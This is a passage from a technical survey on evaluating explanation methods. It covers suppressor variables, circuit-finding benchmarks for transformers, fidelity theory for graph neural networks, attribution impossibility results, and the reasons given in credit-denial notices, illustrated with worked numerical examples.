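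Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no". They argue that an explainer that fails on additive models shouldn't be expected to succeed on ordinary neural networks, whose features interact more. They acknowledge that this kind of test can identify bad explainers but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models.

### Suppressor variables

Even with a model of two features and two known weights, researchers disagree about what an accurate explanation should say. Haufe and colleagues (2014) raised the problem in a paper on linear models of brain recordings. Imagine that one electrode picks up a brain signal mixed with interference from eye movements, while another, near the eye, picks up only the interference. If the label is *y* and the interference is *d*, the readings are

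*x*₁ = *y* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*.

The model *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers the label perfectly, even though *x*₂ has no statistical relationship with the label. Here *x*₂ is a suppressor variable, a feature that helps a model only by cancelling noise in another feature.

Suppose *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and *d* is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A classifier that used only the sign of *x*₁ would be right about 69 percent of the time. One that used only *x*₂ would be right half the time, and one that used both could always be right. When *y* is 1 and *d* is −3, *x*₁ is −2 and *x*₂ is −3, so the model outputs −2 + 3 = 1. The contribution of *x*₁ is −2, which favours the wrong label, and the contribution of *x*₂ is +3. The larger score, and the only one that favours the correct label, therefore goes to the feature unrelated to the label.

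When SHAP treats the features as independent, it reports exactly these contributions. A version that accounts for the correlation assigns about 0.27 to *x*₁ and about 0.73 to *x*₂, so the suppressor still receives most of the attribution. Fidelity+ also rates *x*₂ as important, because setting it to its average of zero changes the output from 1 to −2 and reverses the label.

The cancellation doesn't have to be perfect. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation of *c*, the best linear classifier gives *x*₂ a weight of −*c* × *s*₁/*s*₂ for every unit of weight on *x*₁. If the correlation is 0.8 and *s*₁ is twice *s*₂, that weight is −1.6, so a suppressor can have a larger weight, in absolute value, than the only informative feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues,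 2023) derives what popular explainers do with a two-feature problem of this kind. Most give the suppressor some importance whenever the noise is correlated.

Haufe, Wilming and their colleagues regard this as a failure because they think a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They have a practical reason, since a neuroscientist who sees a large weight on an electrode is likely to conclude that the brain activity of interest occurs nearby. Haufe and colleagues recommend converting a linear model's weights into a pattern that reflects each feature's covariance with the model's output. In the example, this covariance is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, so the suppressor disappears from the explanation.

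NIST's definition of explanation accuracy leads to the opposite answer, that a score of zero for *x*₂ is false, because the model calculated *x*₁ − *x*₂. An explanation that mentions only *x*₁ cannot account for an output of 1 when *x*₁ is −2. A developer also needs to know about *x*₂, because the model will make mistakes if the electrode near the eye stops working.

The second answer correctly describes the model, though many readers want to learn what the first one tells them. This is another case of the difference between model rationale and task rationale, but here the model has found the best possible solution and isn't relying on a spurious cue. A number can't settle the dispute because it leaves out what a feature is important *for*. The sentence "the model subtracts *x*₂ to remove interference from *x*₁" would satisfy both sides. A benchmark whose answer key comes from the weights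 will therefore rank explainers differently from one whose key comes from statistical associations, even on a model that everyone understands. Carmichael and Scheirer's random formulas avoid the problem because each feature varies independently, so none can cancel another's noise.

### Circuits and compiled transformers

Researchers use formulas and rules to test whether an explainer finds the right inputs. Many also want to know which parts of a network carry out a particular task. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, usually with the connections between them, that researchers claim does this. Circuit accuracy is how closely a proposed circuit matches the known one. Circuit fidelity is how well the network still performs the task when researchers switch off everything outside the proposed circuit, much as they keep only the selected part of an input when measuring Fidelity−.

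Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's, and small networks called MLPs process each token's stream separately. Both add their results to the stream, where later components can use them.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) turns a program into a transformer without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 around operations that transformers can perform. At each position in a text, one program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, selects all the positions up to and including the current one, and averages their marks. For the text "x a x c", the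 marks are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5.

Tracr works out which values each variable in the program can take and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. It turns the marking step into an MLP, and the selecting and averaging steps into an attention head. It then places the MLP in a layer before the head, which uses the marks, and writes the weights. The true circuit for this program is one MLP followed by one attention head, so an explainer that names any other component is wrong.

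A compiled transformer is an unusually easy test for explanation methods because its variables occupy separate dimensions, most of its weights are zero, and components outside the circuit do nothing. A program could find many of these circuits by looking for non-zero weights. Trained networks, by contrast, spread information across overlapping dimensions and have few inactive components.

### Training a network to contain a circuit

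In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) try to make the test more realistic by training ordinary-looking transformers to carry out a known program with chosen components. Their method relies on swapping activations, the numbers a component produces, between two inputs.

In the "x" program, suppose the main input is "x a x c" and the other is "a a a x", so the correct outputs at the last position are 0.5 and 0.25. If the researchers run the network on the main input but replace the activations of the MLP that marks each "x" with those from the other input, the output should change to 0.25, because the head will average the other input's marks. Training rewards the network for this change. It also rewards the network for keeping its output at 0.5 when the researchers swap the activations of a component outside the circuit. Without this second reward, the network could carry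 out the program in the chosen components while also using others.

The resulting networks have weights more like those of naturally trained ones, and Gupta and colleagues also trained larger circuits than Tracr usually supplies. However, the key is no longer certain by construction, because its accuracy depends on the training, which tests swaps on a particular set of inputs. Circuit-finding methods that swap activations may also have an advantage, because the researchers used the same operation to create the key.

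Gupta and colleagues then scored several of these methods against the known circuits. ACDC did best. It works backwards through the network, removing one connection at a time and restoring it if the output changes too much. This is slow, and a faster method uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each connection. The version that scored close to ACDC averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does for inputs.

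Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, who introduced ACDC in 2023, had already applied it to GPT-2 Small, a naturally trained language model from 2019, on a task that requires completing a year with a later one. ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had identified all 68 by hand. But nobody knows the model's true circuit, so this result shows only that the two investigations agreed, and both relied on interventions. The InterpBench result is better evidence of accuracy, even though the networks are less interesting.

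The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), combines both kinds of network. It includes an InterpBench model, where it scores each method's ranking of connections by AUROC against the known circuit. For naturally trained language models it has to use fidelity. If *m* measures performance on a task, the fidelity of a circuit *C* is

[*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] ÷ [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)],

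where *N* is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything switched off. If the network scores 4, the empty circuit 0 and the proposed circuit 3.4, fidelity is 0.85.

MIB calculates this for a range of circuit sizes and summarizes the results with two scores. One measures how well the circuits perform the task, and the other measures how closely their performance matches the whole network's, penalizing a fidelity of 1.2 as much as one of 0.8. The distinction matters because some components make a model worse at its task. In GPT-2 Small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found attention heads that make the correct answer less likely when the model has to work out which of two people received something. A circuit without these heads would perform better but represent the model less accurately.

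Methods that estimate effects from gradients and methods that learn which connections to keep did best at finding circuits on the MIB benchmark. But only one of its models has a known circuit, so a method can do well on most of the benchmark without finding circuits that anyone has verified.

### Switching components off

Researchers can switch off a component by setting its output to zero, replacing the output with its average over many inputs, or replacing it with the component's output on a different input. Suppose a component always outputs 5, whatever the text, and later components rely on that constant. Setting the output to zero will damage the network, so the component appears to belong to the circuit, but replacing the output with its average changes nothing, so the component appears irrelevant. Both results are correct, since the network depends on the constant but the constant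 contains no information about the text.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the two-person task reproduces 87 percent of GPT-2 Small's performance in their own test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the fidelity scores of published circuits are highly sensitive to apparently minor changes in procedure, including whether researchers switch off whole components or only the connections between them. They conclude that a score depends on the researchers' method as well as the circuit, and that the method of switching off components partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

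A published fidelity of 87 percent for one circuit can't be compared with 95 percent for another unless researchers switched components off in the same way for both. A network with a known circuit partly solves this problem, because researchers can check which method of switching components off gives the true circuit a better score than other candidate circuits. But the best method for a compiled network may not be the best for GPT-2.

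### Several circuits for one behaviour

Choosing a procedure doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Consider a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has four hidden units, each of which outputs 0 when its formula is negative:

- *h*₁ = *a* + *b*
- *h*₂ = *a* + *b* − 1
- *h*₃ = *a* − *b*
- *h*₄ = *b* − *a*

The network computes ½(*h*₁ − 2*h*₂) + ½(*h*₃ + *h*₄) and outputs 1 if the total is more than 0.25. Keeping only *h*₁ and *h*₂ gives the right answer on all four possible inputs, and so does keeping only *h*₃ and *h*₄. The two circuits share no units and use different methods. The first adds the inputs and corrects for the case where both are 1, while the second detects whether they differ. A test that keeps only the proposed circuit would give both a perfect score.

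This resembles the problem of redundant evidence in graphs, except that the duplication is inside the model. Because the weights are known, we can see that the full network uses both halves, so each of the two circuits is an incomplete explanation. An investigator who found one of these circuits in a trained network might miss the other.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in very small networks trained on logical functions, where they could list all the candidate explanations instead of relying on a search method. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. In the example above, one could describe *h*₁ and *h*₂ as checking whether the sum is odd, or as checking for "*a* or *b*, but not both". They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for the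 parts of the network that might carry them out. The ambiguity remained, because several algorithms fitted one network and one algorithm fitted several parts of it.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not be necessary if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. That is reasonable for some purposes, but it abandons accuracy as NIST defines it, because two incompatible accounts of how a model reached its output can't both be correct. Méloux and colleagues add that if understanding does require a unique explanation, researchers will need stricter criteria. One addition would be to test the model with the proposed circuit switched off, as well as with everything around it switched off. In the four-unit network, the answers would remain correct without *h*₁ and *h*₂, which would show that another circuit also produces them.

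### A trained model without a program

The computation a language model such as GPT-2 learns in training isn't known in advance, so studies of these models have to check explanations against the effects of interventions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) did this for learned features of GPT-2 Small. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each number corresponds to a recognizable concept, but MIB found that such features were no better than individual neurons for locating the variables a model uses, which gives some reason for doubt.

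The autoencoder supplied 32,768 features of GPT-2's eighth layer (layer 7, counting from 0). Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One was linear and the other was a small neural network. They explained the probes with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method. They then increased each of 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured how far this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

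SHAP's scores were weakly related to the size of these effects, with rank correlations of 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one, and had no reliable relationship with their direction. The linear probe's raw weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. On the neural probe, the explainers agreed with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much more than with the interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between explainers is not evidence that they have found features with causal effects.

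That conclusion is sound, but the results don't show that SHAP misdescribed the model it was given, because the explainers were applied to the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2. SHAP's values are exact for the linear probe, so any disagreement with GPT-2 must have another source, such as a difference between what the probe uses and what GPT-2 uses. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately because people use such scores to draw conclusions about the language model, and their results are a good reason not to do that.

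Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off one at a time in 100 sentences and compared the effects with SHAP scores for the individual sentence and with scores averaged over many sentences. For the linear probe, the size of the effects had a correlation of 0.41 with the individual scores and −0.27 with the averaged scores. But switching off a feature that is already at zero has no effect, and averaged scores can't show which features are inactive in a particular sentence. When the comparison included only active features, the individual scores no longer predicted the size of the effects better than the averaged scores did, but they still predicted the direction better.

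Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that the source of the change was known. They either added a clause expressing a feeling to a neutral sentence or deleted the only word that expressed a feeling. They measured how well the attribution scores identified the features whose activations had changed. SHAP's AUROC was 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, barely better than chance. The deletions did usually affect the model's output, since GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the expected direction for 77 percent of them.

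Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler reason may also be that a feature that responded to the deleted word is likely to be near zero in the edited sentence, so a score based on the feature's current value could miss it. Explainers had similar trouble with absent watermarks in tests by Zhou and colleagues. The GPT-2 result comes from one layer of one small model on one task, but an explainer that overlooks absences would have the same weakness in a larger model.

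## What theory says about the link between fidelity and accuracy

Nobody knows the true reasons for most trained models' predictions, so researchers would like a proof that a high fidelity score goes with an accurate explanation. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) prove two results that come close to this in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. One connects explanations of a classifier with explanations of its task, and the other describes an idealized case in which a fidelity score ranks explanations correctly. Neither covers the scores people calculate for ordinary trained networks.

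### Explainable tasks and explainable classifiers

An explanation function, Ψ, selects a subgraph Ψ(*G*) from every graph *G*. Zheng and colleagues call a task explainable if some such function selects a small subgraph of each graph that contains almost all of the graph's information about the correct label. They call a classifier explainable if the same holds for the classifier's output.

Both definitions use mutual information, I(*A*; *B*), the average number of bits that *B* reveals about *A*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. I(*A*; *B* | *C*) is what *B* reveals to someone who already knows *C*. If *Y* is the correct label and *Ŷ* the classifier's output, the definitions are

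Explainable task: I(*Y*; *G* | Ψ(*G*)) ≤ κ

Explainable classifier: I(*Ŷ*; *G* | Ψ(*G*)) ≤ ζ

where κ and ζ are small. In both cases the average number of edges in Ψ(*G*) must also stay below a limit. (The paper's own formula conditions on the graph containing the explanation, which amounts to the same thing under the uniqueness condition described below.)

BA-2Motifs is an explainable task. Its two classes are equally common, so the label carries one bit of information. The motif determines the label, so the rest of the graph adds no further information about it. The motifs have five or six edges, with an average of 5.5.

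A network can be explainable when its task is not, and vice versa. For example, a network that outputs "ring" for every graph is perfectly explainable, even by an empty subgraph, because its output never changes, whether or not its task is explainable.

### Theorem 1

Zheng and colleagues connect the two definitions in their Theorem 1, which requires a form of uniqueness. If a subgraph is the explanation for one graph, it must also be the explanation for every other graph that contains it. They state that the answer keys for BA-2Motifs, Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid and MUTAG meet this condition, but that is doubtful for MUTAG's molecules. A molecule with both an NO2 group and an NH2 group contains two keys, so it would need two different explanations. BA-2Motifs has a milder problem, because every house contains the five edges of a ring. The condition holds there only if a ring with an extra edge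 between its nodes doesn't count as a match.

Suppose the condition holds, the classifier's error rate is ε, and the explanation leaves at most ζ bits of the classifier's output unexplained. The same explanation then leaves at most

ζ + *h*(ε) + ε log₂(*c* − 1)

bits of the correct label unexplained. Here *c* is the number of classes, and *h*(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) measures the uncertainty about an event with probability ε.

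With two classes the last term is zero, because log₂ 1 = 0. If the explanation accounts for the output perfectly (ζ = 0) and the classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time, the limit is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.07, or 0.29 bits, which is substantial because the whole label carries at most one bit. The limit is 0.08 bits at an error rate of 1 percent and 0.70 bits at 19 percent, the error rate of the ordinary GNN that Müller and colleagues tested on Mutagenicity. A perfect explanation of that network could therefore leave most of the label unexplained.

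The proof adds two amounts of missing information. The first is what the explanation leaves unknown about the output, which is at most ζ bits. The second is what remains unknown once the output is known too, which is only the information needed to tell when the classifier is wrong. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this second amount to the sum of the other two terms.

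The converse of the theorem also holds for tasks with two classes. If a task is explainable and the best possible classifier hardly ever errs, any classifier that is nearly as accurate is also explainable. The general bound is complicated, but the argument is simpler for benchmarks in which the motif fully determines the label, because the motif then also determines the output except when the classifier errs. At an error rate of 5 percent, the motif therefore leaves at most 0.29 bits of the output unexplained.

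### What the theorem leaves open

This second direction does not support the assumption of Dai and colleagues that a GNN must capture the planted pattern to train successfully, because mutual information measures how well a subgraph predicts the network's output, whatever the network used. One of Fontanesi's networks classified every BA-2Motifs graph correctly, apparently by average degree. Anyone who knows which motif a graph contains can therefore predict that network's output with certainty. By the definition above, the motif is a perfect explanation, even though the network may never have detected a ring or a house.

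An explanation in this sense summarizes a classifier's outputs well over a collection of graphs. It can differ from the model rationale whenever two features of the data are correlated.

The theorem also contains no removal test, so it does not show that Fidelity+, Fidelity− or any other particular score is reliable. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their mutual information is impractical to estimate. With 25 nodes there are 300 possible edges and therefore 2³⁰⁰ possible graphs, and no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of them. They therefore use fidelity scores as substitutes for the mutual information, and call a score well-behaved if it always ranks explanations in the same order as the mutual information.

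### A case in which fidelity ranks correctly

Proposition 2 of the same paper gives conditions under which one such substitute, Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−, is well-behaved:

- Every graph with a given number of nodes can occur, including very sparse ones, and its edges occur independently of each other.
- The label is 1 if the graph contains one fixed motif and 0 otherwise.
- The classifier follows this rule without error on every graph.
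- When the motif is present, the explainer returns exactly the motif with probability *p* and nothing otherwise.

The proof also needs removal to work, so there can't be a second copy of the motif elsewhere in the graph.

Take a graph that contains the motif. If the explainer returns it, removing it changes the output and keeping it alone does not, so Fidelity+ is 1, Fidelity− is 0 and the difference is 1. If the explainer returns nothing, removing nothing changes nothing, while keeping nothing loses the motif. Fidelity+ is then 0, Fidelity− is 1 and the difference is −1. Graphs without the motif contribute 0. The average difference is therefore

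(2*p* − 1) × (share of graphs that contain the motif).

If half the graphs contain the motif, an explainer that finds it 90 percent of the time scores 0.4, and one that finds it 60 percent of the time scores 0.1. (The printed proof sets Fidelity− to 0 even when the explainer returns nothing, which doesn't follow from the paper's definitions, but the ranking is the same either way.)

The result is correct but modest, because it covers only explainers that differ in how often they find the whole motif. Real explainers also return half the motif, or the motif plus irrelevant parts of the input.

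### Graphs that the network never saw

The most important assumption is that the classifier is right on every graph. Training and testing can show only that a network is usually right on graphs like those in its dataset. Fidelity+ also depends on the network's output for the graph with the explanation removed, and Fidelity− on its output for the explanation alone. Such out-of-distribution inputs may never occur in the data, so a network could give any output for them without losing test accuracy.

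The graph with 30 edges and a five-edge ring shows how this can reverse a ranking. An ideal network outputs "ring" whenever there is a ring, while a second network does so only if the graph also has at least ten edges. If every graph in the dataset has at least ten edges, both networks have perfect accuracy. The table gives Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− for four explanations.

| Edges named | Ideal network | Network that needs ten edges |
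|---|---|---|
| The five ring edges | 1 | 0 |
| The ring and five filler edges | 1 | 1 |
| Three ring edges and two filler edges | 0 | 0 |
| None | −1 | −1 |

On the second network, the correct explanation scores no higher than one that misses two of the ring's edges, and lower than one that is half filler. The filler helps only because it makes the fragment big enough. The score accurately reflects the network's failure on five-edge graphs, but that failure played no part in the network's output for the full graph.

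Zheng and colleagues give a similar example with a large random graph and a ring through all its nodes. They report that a random selection of edges scores better than the ring. Under their own definitions, the two appear to tie at 0 as the graph grows. A tie still shows that the score isn't well-behaved, because it doesn't distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one.

They also tested a trained network on one BA-2Motifs graph, comparing the planted motif with a deliberately wrong explanation that differed from it by ten edges. The motif had a Fidelity+ of −0.012 and a Fidelity− of −0.036, while the wrong explanation had −0.010 and −0.052, which is slightly better on both scores. Randomly removing about a tenth of the motif's edges lowered the probability of the class by 0.169 on average. This suggests that the network did respond to the motif, and that the scores were near zero because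 removing all of it produced a graph the network couldn't interpret, not because the network outputs this class by default. The graph was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

One response is to restrict which alterations count. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs about its own model, defines faithfulness by two conditions. *Agreement* means that importance scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the model's input or internal variables. *Validity* means that training prepared the model for such alterations. The Guide Labs model learned to fill in masked words, so a text with a masked word is a familiar input. FunnyBirds meets the validity condition for images.

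Validity rules out the ten-edge problem but also excludes most existing models. It doesn't determine which alteration to use when the model has seen more than one in training. Masking a word hides its identity but keeps its place in the input, while deleting it removes both, so the two can affect the output differently even if the model was trained on both.

### Scores that are not interchangeable

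Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, write the common scores in one form to show how much these scores depend on the alteration. Sufficiency depends on how much altering the graph outside the explanation changes the output on average, and necessity depends on how much altering the explanation itself changes it. Each particular score comes from choosing a measure of change and a rule for selecting alterations. For example, Fidelity− deletes everything outside the explanation at once, while the unfaithfulness score of Agarwal and colleagues sets the features there to zero.

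Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for a suitable network and graph, changing only the rule for selecting alterations can move either quantity across its entire possible range. For the network that needs ten edges, for example, the ring looks perfectly sufficient as an explanation if a researcher deletes one filler edge at a time, because the output never changes, but completely insufficient if the researcher deletes all 25 filler edges together, because the output always changes. Customers would therefore learn very little from such a score if a bank reported it without saying how it altered the input.

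Their experiment on this point is weaker than the proof. They scored the explanations of three networks that select a subgraph before classifying it. On graphs like the training data, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 under one rule, while LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84 under another. The order changed, but these gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs.

They also prove that adding any number of irrelevant edges to an explanation does not change its Fidelity+. In a line of 100 nodes, a one-layer network can use only the edge that leads to the node it is classifying. An explanation that names only that edge has the same Fidelity+ as one that names all 99, because removing either set cuts the node off from the only neighbour the network can use.

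An explanation is perfectly faithful, or "strictly faithful" in Azzolin and colleagues' terms, if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. Many GNNs are designed to be injective, which means that different neighbourhoods always produce different internal representations. This makes them good at telling graphs apart, but it also means that every edge within reach has some effect on the output, even if removing it only moves a probability from 0.9500 to 0.9499. The only strictly faithful explanation is therefore the whole graph for an injective network that classifies graphs, and everything within reach of the node for one that classifies nodes using messages from neighbours. Neither explanation depends on the learned weights, so either could be written down before the network is trained.

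The whole graph is literally an accurate explanation, because every edge contributed. To make the explanation useful, someone has to decide which effects are too small to count as reasons, and nothing in the network determines that cutoff. Jacovi and Goldberg's request for degrees of faithfulness makes more sense given this result, since explanations that reveal nothing would score well under a strict standard.

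### Enough but not needed

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, describe a conflict that doesn't depend on tiny effects or unfamiliar graphs. Their classifier labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge. In a triangle, each single edge is therefore a smallest subgraph that produces the positive label. They call such a subgraph a trivial explanation and show that, under idealized assumptions, the training objectives of several popular self-explaining GNNs favour it.

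Removing the named edge from the triangle leaves two edges, so the label stays positive and the explanation's necessity is 0. The overall faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so it is also 0. Only an explanation that names all three edges can score above 0, and in a graph with 30 edges it would have to name all 30.

The single edge is still a true explanation, because the reason for the label is that there is an edge, and the named edge shows this. Naming every edge is also reasonable, because each of them would have been enough. One edge is enough evidence that the label is right, but someone who wants to change the label needs to know about all of them.

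Two different classifiers can also have identical trivial explanations, which bears more directly on accuracy. Suppose a second classifier labels a graph positive if every node has at least one edge. A single edge with its two endpoints meets this rule too. On every graph that both classifiers label positive, the smallest sufficient subgraph is one edge, so the explanation can't show which rule the classifier follows.

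Whether a fidelity test reveals the difference depends on whether nodes left without edges are also removed, a detail that papers can easily leave out. Suppose a researcher keeps one edge of the triangle and deletes the other two. If the third node is removed too, both classifiers still output "positive", and Fidelity− is 0 for both. If the third node stays, it has no edges, so the second classifier changes its output and its Fidelity− rises to 1.

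### A limit on attribution scores

Importance scores have a related limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. The theorems show that, when the range of possible models is rich enough, such a method may do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near the input.

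The difficulty arises even in models with one feature. The models *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so a complete method has to give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But if *x* rises to 1.1, *f* rises to 1.1 while *g* falls to 0.88. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output.

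Fidelity+ doesn't help, because setting *x* to zero lowers both outputs by 1. Removing a feature can have a very different effect from changing it slightly, as with the sine rule that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used. A high fidelity score based on removal therefore doesn't justify conclusions about small changes.

### Three choices in every score

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a fidelity score combines three choices. *Comparisons* are the altered inputs the researcher runs the model on. An *assessment* specifies which model response to each altered input counts in the explanation's favour. *Aggregation* turns the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight published scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

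For a single input, Fidelity+ makes one comparison and counts a fall in the model's score as favourable. A score called PGI adds random noise to the most important features and counts a change in either direction as favourable. An alteration that raises the model's score therefore improves PGI but worsens Fidelity+. Infidelity, another of the eight, tests whether the importance scores predict the size of each change and averages the squared errors.

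To prove that such choices matter, Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four features that scores 20 when all four are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three sets of importance scores for this model. Fidelity+ and Fidelity− use only the two features that each set ranks highest.

| Importance scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fidelity− (lower is better) | Fidelity+ (higher is better) |
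|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation ranks first on each measure. The importance scores in the top row give the exact effect of removing any one feature, yet they rank last on both kinds of fidelity because the features interact when the researcher removes two at a time. The model itself is ordinary, in that its score never falls when a feature is added.

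### Credit-denial notices

Their main example is a case where the law requires accuracy. A US lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons. The regulation's official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their method takes the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference applicant, divides it among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

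Suppose four factors raise an applicant's predicted risk of default, measured in log-odds. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 when they occur together and nothing otherwise. Shapley values split that 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent credit inquiries.

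Both kinds of fidelity can be calculated for this example by replacing factors with the reference applicant's values:

| Reasons in the notice | Shapley total | Fidelity+ (higher is better) | Fidelity− (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Missed payments, short history | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history, heavy credit use | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

The notice produced by the Shapley method scores better on Fidelity−. The notice listing missed payments and short history scores better on Fidelity+, because correcting the short history removes the whole joint effect. The two scores therefore rank these notices in opposite orders, even though the model is a short sum that anyone can check.

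Shanklin and colleagues test these choices against the purposes of the notice, one of which is to let applicants find errors and improve their records. Correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting missed payments. If that entry were wrong, the Shapley notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. But naming the factors with the largest individual effects would miss factors that back each other up, as removing one part of a bird at a time does. If either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, neither would appear to matter. They conclude that the purpose counts against the Shapley ranking but doesn't provide a rule to replace it.

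The main reason for an applicant's risk can depend on which reference applicant is used for comparison. Suppose a model adds 1 to the risk for every ten percentage points of credit use and 1 for every inquiry, and the applicant has 70 percent credit use and four inquiries. Compared with someone who barely qualified, with 60 percent credit use and one inquiry, credit use adds 1 and inquiries add 3, so inquiries are the main reason. Compared with an excellent applicant, with 10 percent credit use and no inquiries, credit use adds 6 and inquiries add 4, so credit use is the main reason.

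A notice is supposed to explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold. One of the regulator's example methods similarly compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a more favourable profile.

### One truth or several questions

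Fidelity scores could disagree because they are imperfect estimates of one quantity, the match between an explanation and the model's real reasons. Researchers would then treat the disagreement as measurement error and look for better scores. Or the scores could measure different things, such as whether the output depends on the parts the explanation names or whether those parts would be enough to produce it. No improvement in measurement would then make the scores agree, and researchers would have to choose between them based on the explanation's purpose.

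The ten-edge network fits the idea that the scores disagree because of measurement error. Nobody who asks why it found a ring in a 30-edge graph wants to know how it handles fragments, and a score that avoided fragments would be better for almost any purpose. The credit model fits the idea that the scores correspond to different questions, since they disagree even though every calculation is exact and every reason is known.

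Shanklin and colleagues prefer the view that the scores answer different questions. They argue that a list of important features has no definite meaning until somebody decides how to read it, so requiring the list to be accurate is incomplete without specifying that reading. This argument is persuasive for the scores they examine. They also argue that those scores all judge accuracy by how the model responds to altered inputs, but this follows largely from their decision to study only scores of that kind. Someone who thinks an explanation must describe the model's internal computation, as NIST's definition suggests, would reject that shared standard.

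The two views are compatible if one separates the model from summaries of it. The credit model adds 3 for missed payments, 2.5 for inquiries, and 4 if short history and heavy credit use are both present. That description is the single truth about the model, and it is accurate for every purpose. The disagreement begins when an explainer has to reduce that description to two named factors, because any two leave something out.

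A list used as an answer key has the same limitation. If researchers used the two largest Shapley shares as the key for the credit model, the correct notice would score best on Fidelity− but not on Fidelity+. If they used the two factors with the largest individual effects, the key would be short history and heavy credit use, which would not score best on either measure.

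## Testing fidelity scores against known explanations

If fidelity tracks accuracy, a fidelity score should get worse the more researchers damage a correct explanation. They can test this when they know the correct explanation. They create damaged versions by deleting some of its edges and adding wrong ones, then calculate the fidelity of each version. Because they control the amount of damage, they know how the versions should rank. The test doesn't use an explainer, so a bad result can't be due to a faulty one.

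Zheng and colleagues ran this test on Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid, BA-2Motifs and Mutagenicity, which they call MUTAG. They trained two types of GNN on each dataset, a basic graph convolutional network (GCN) and a GIN, which is better at telling similar graphs apart. The correct explanation was the planted motif in the first three datasets and the NO2 and NH2 groups in Mutagenicity.

### Damaging the motif

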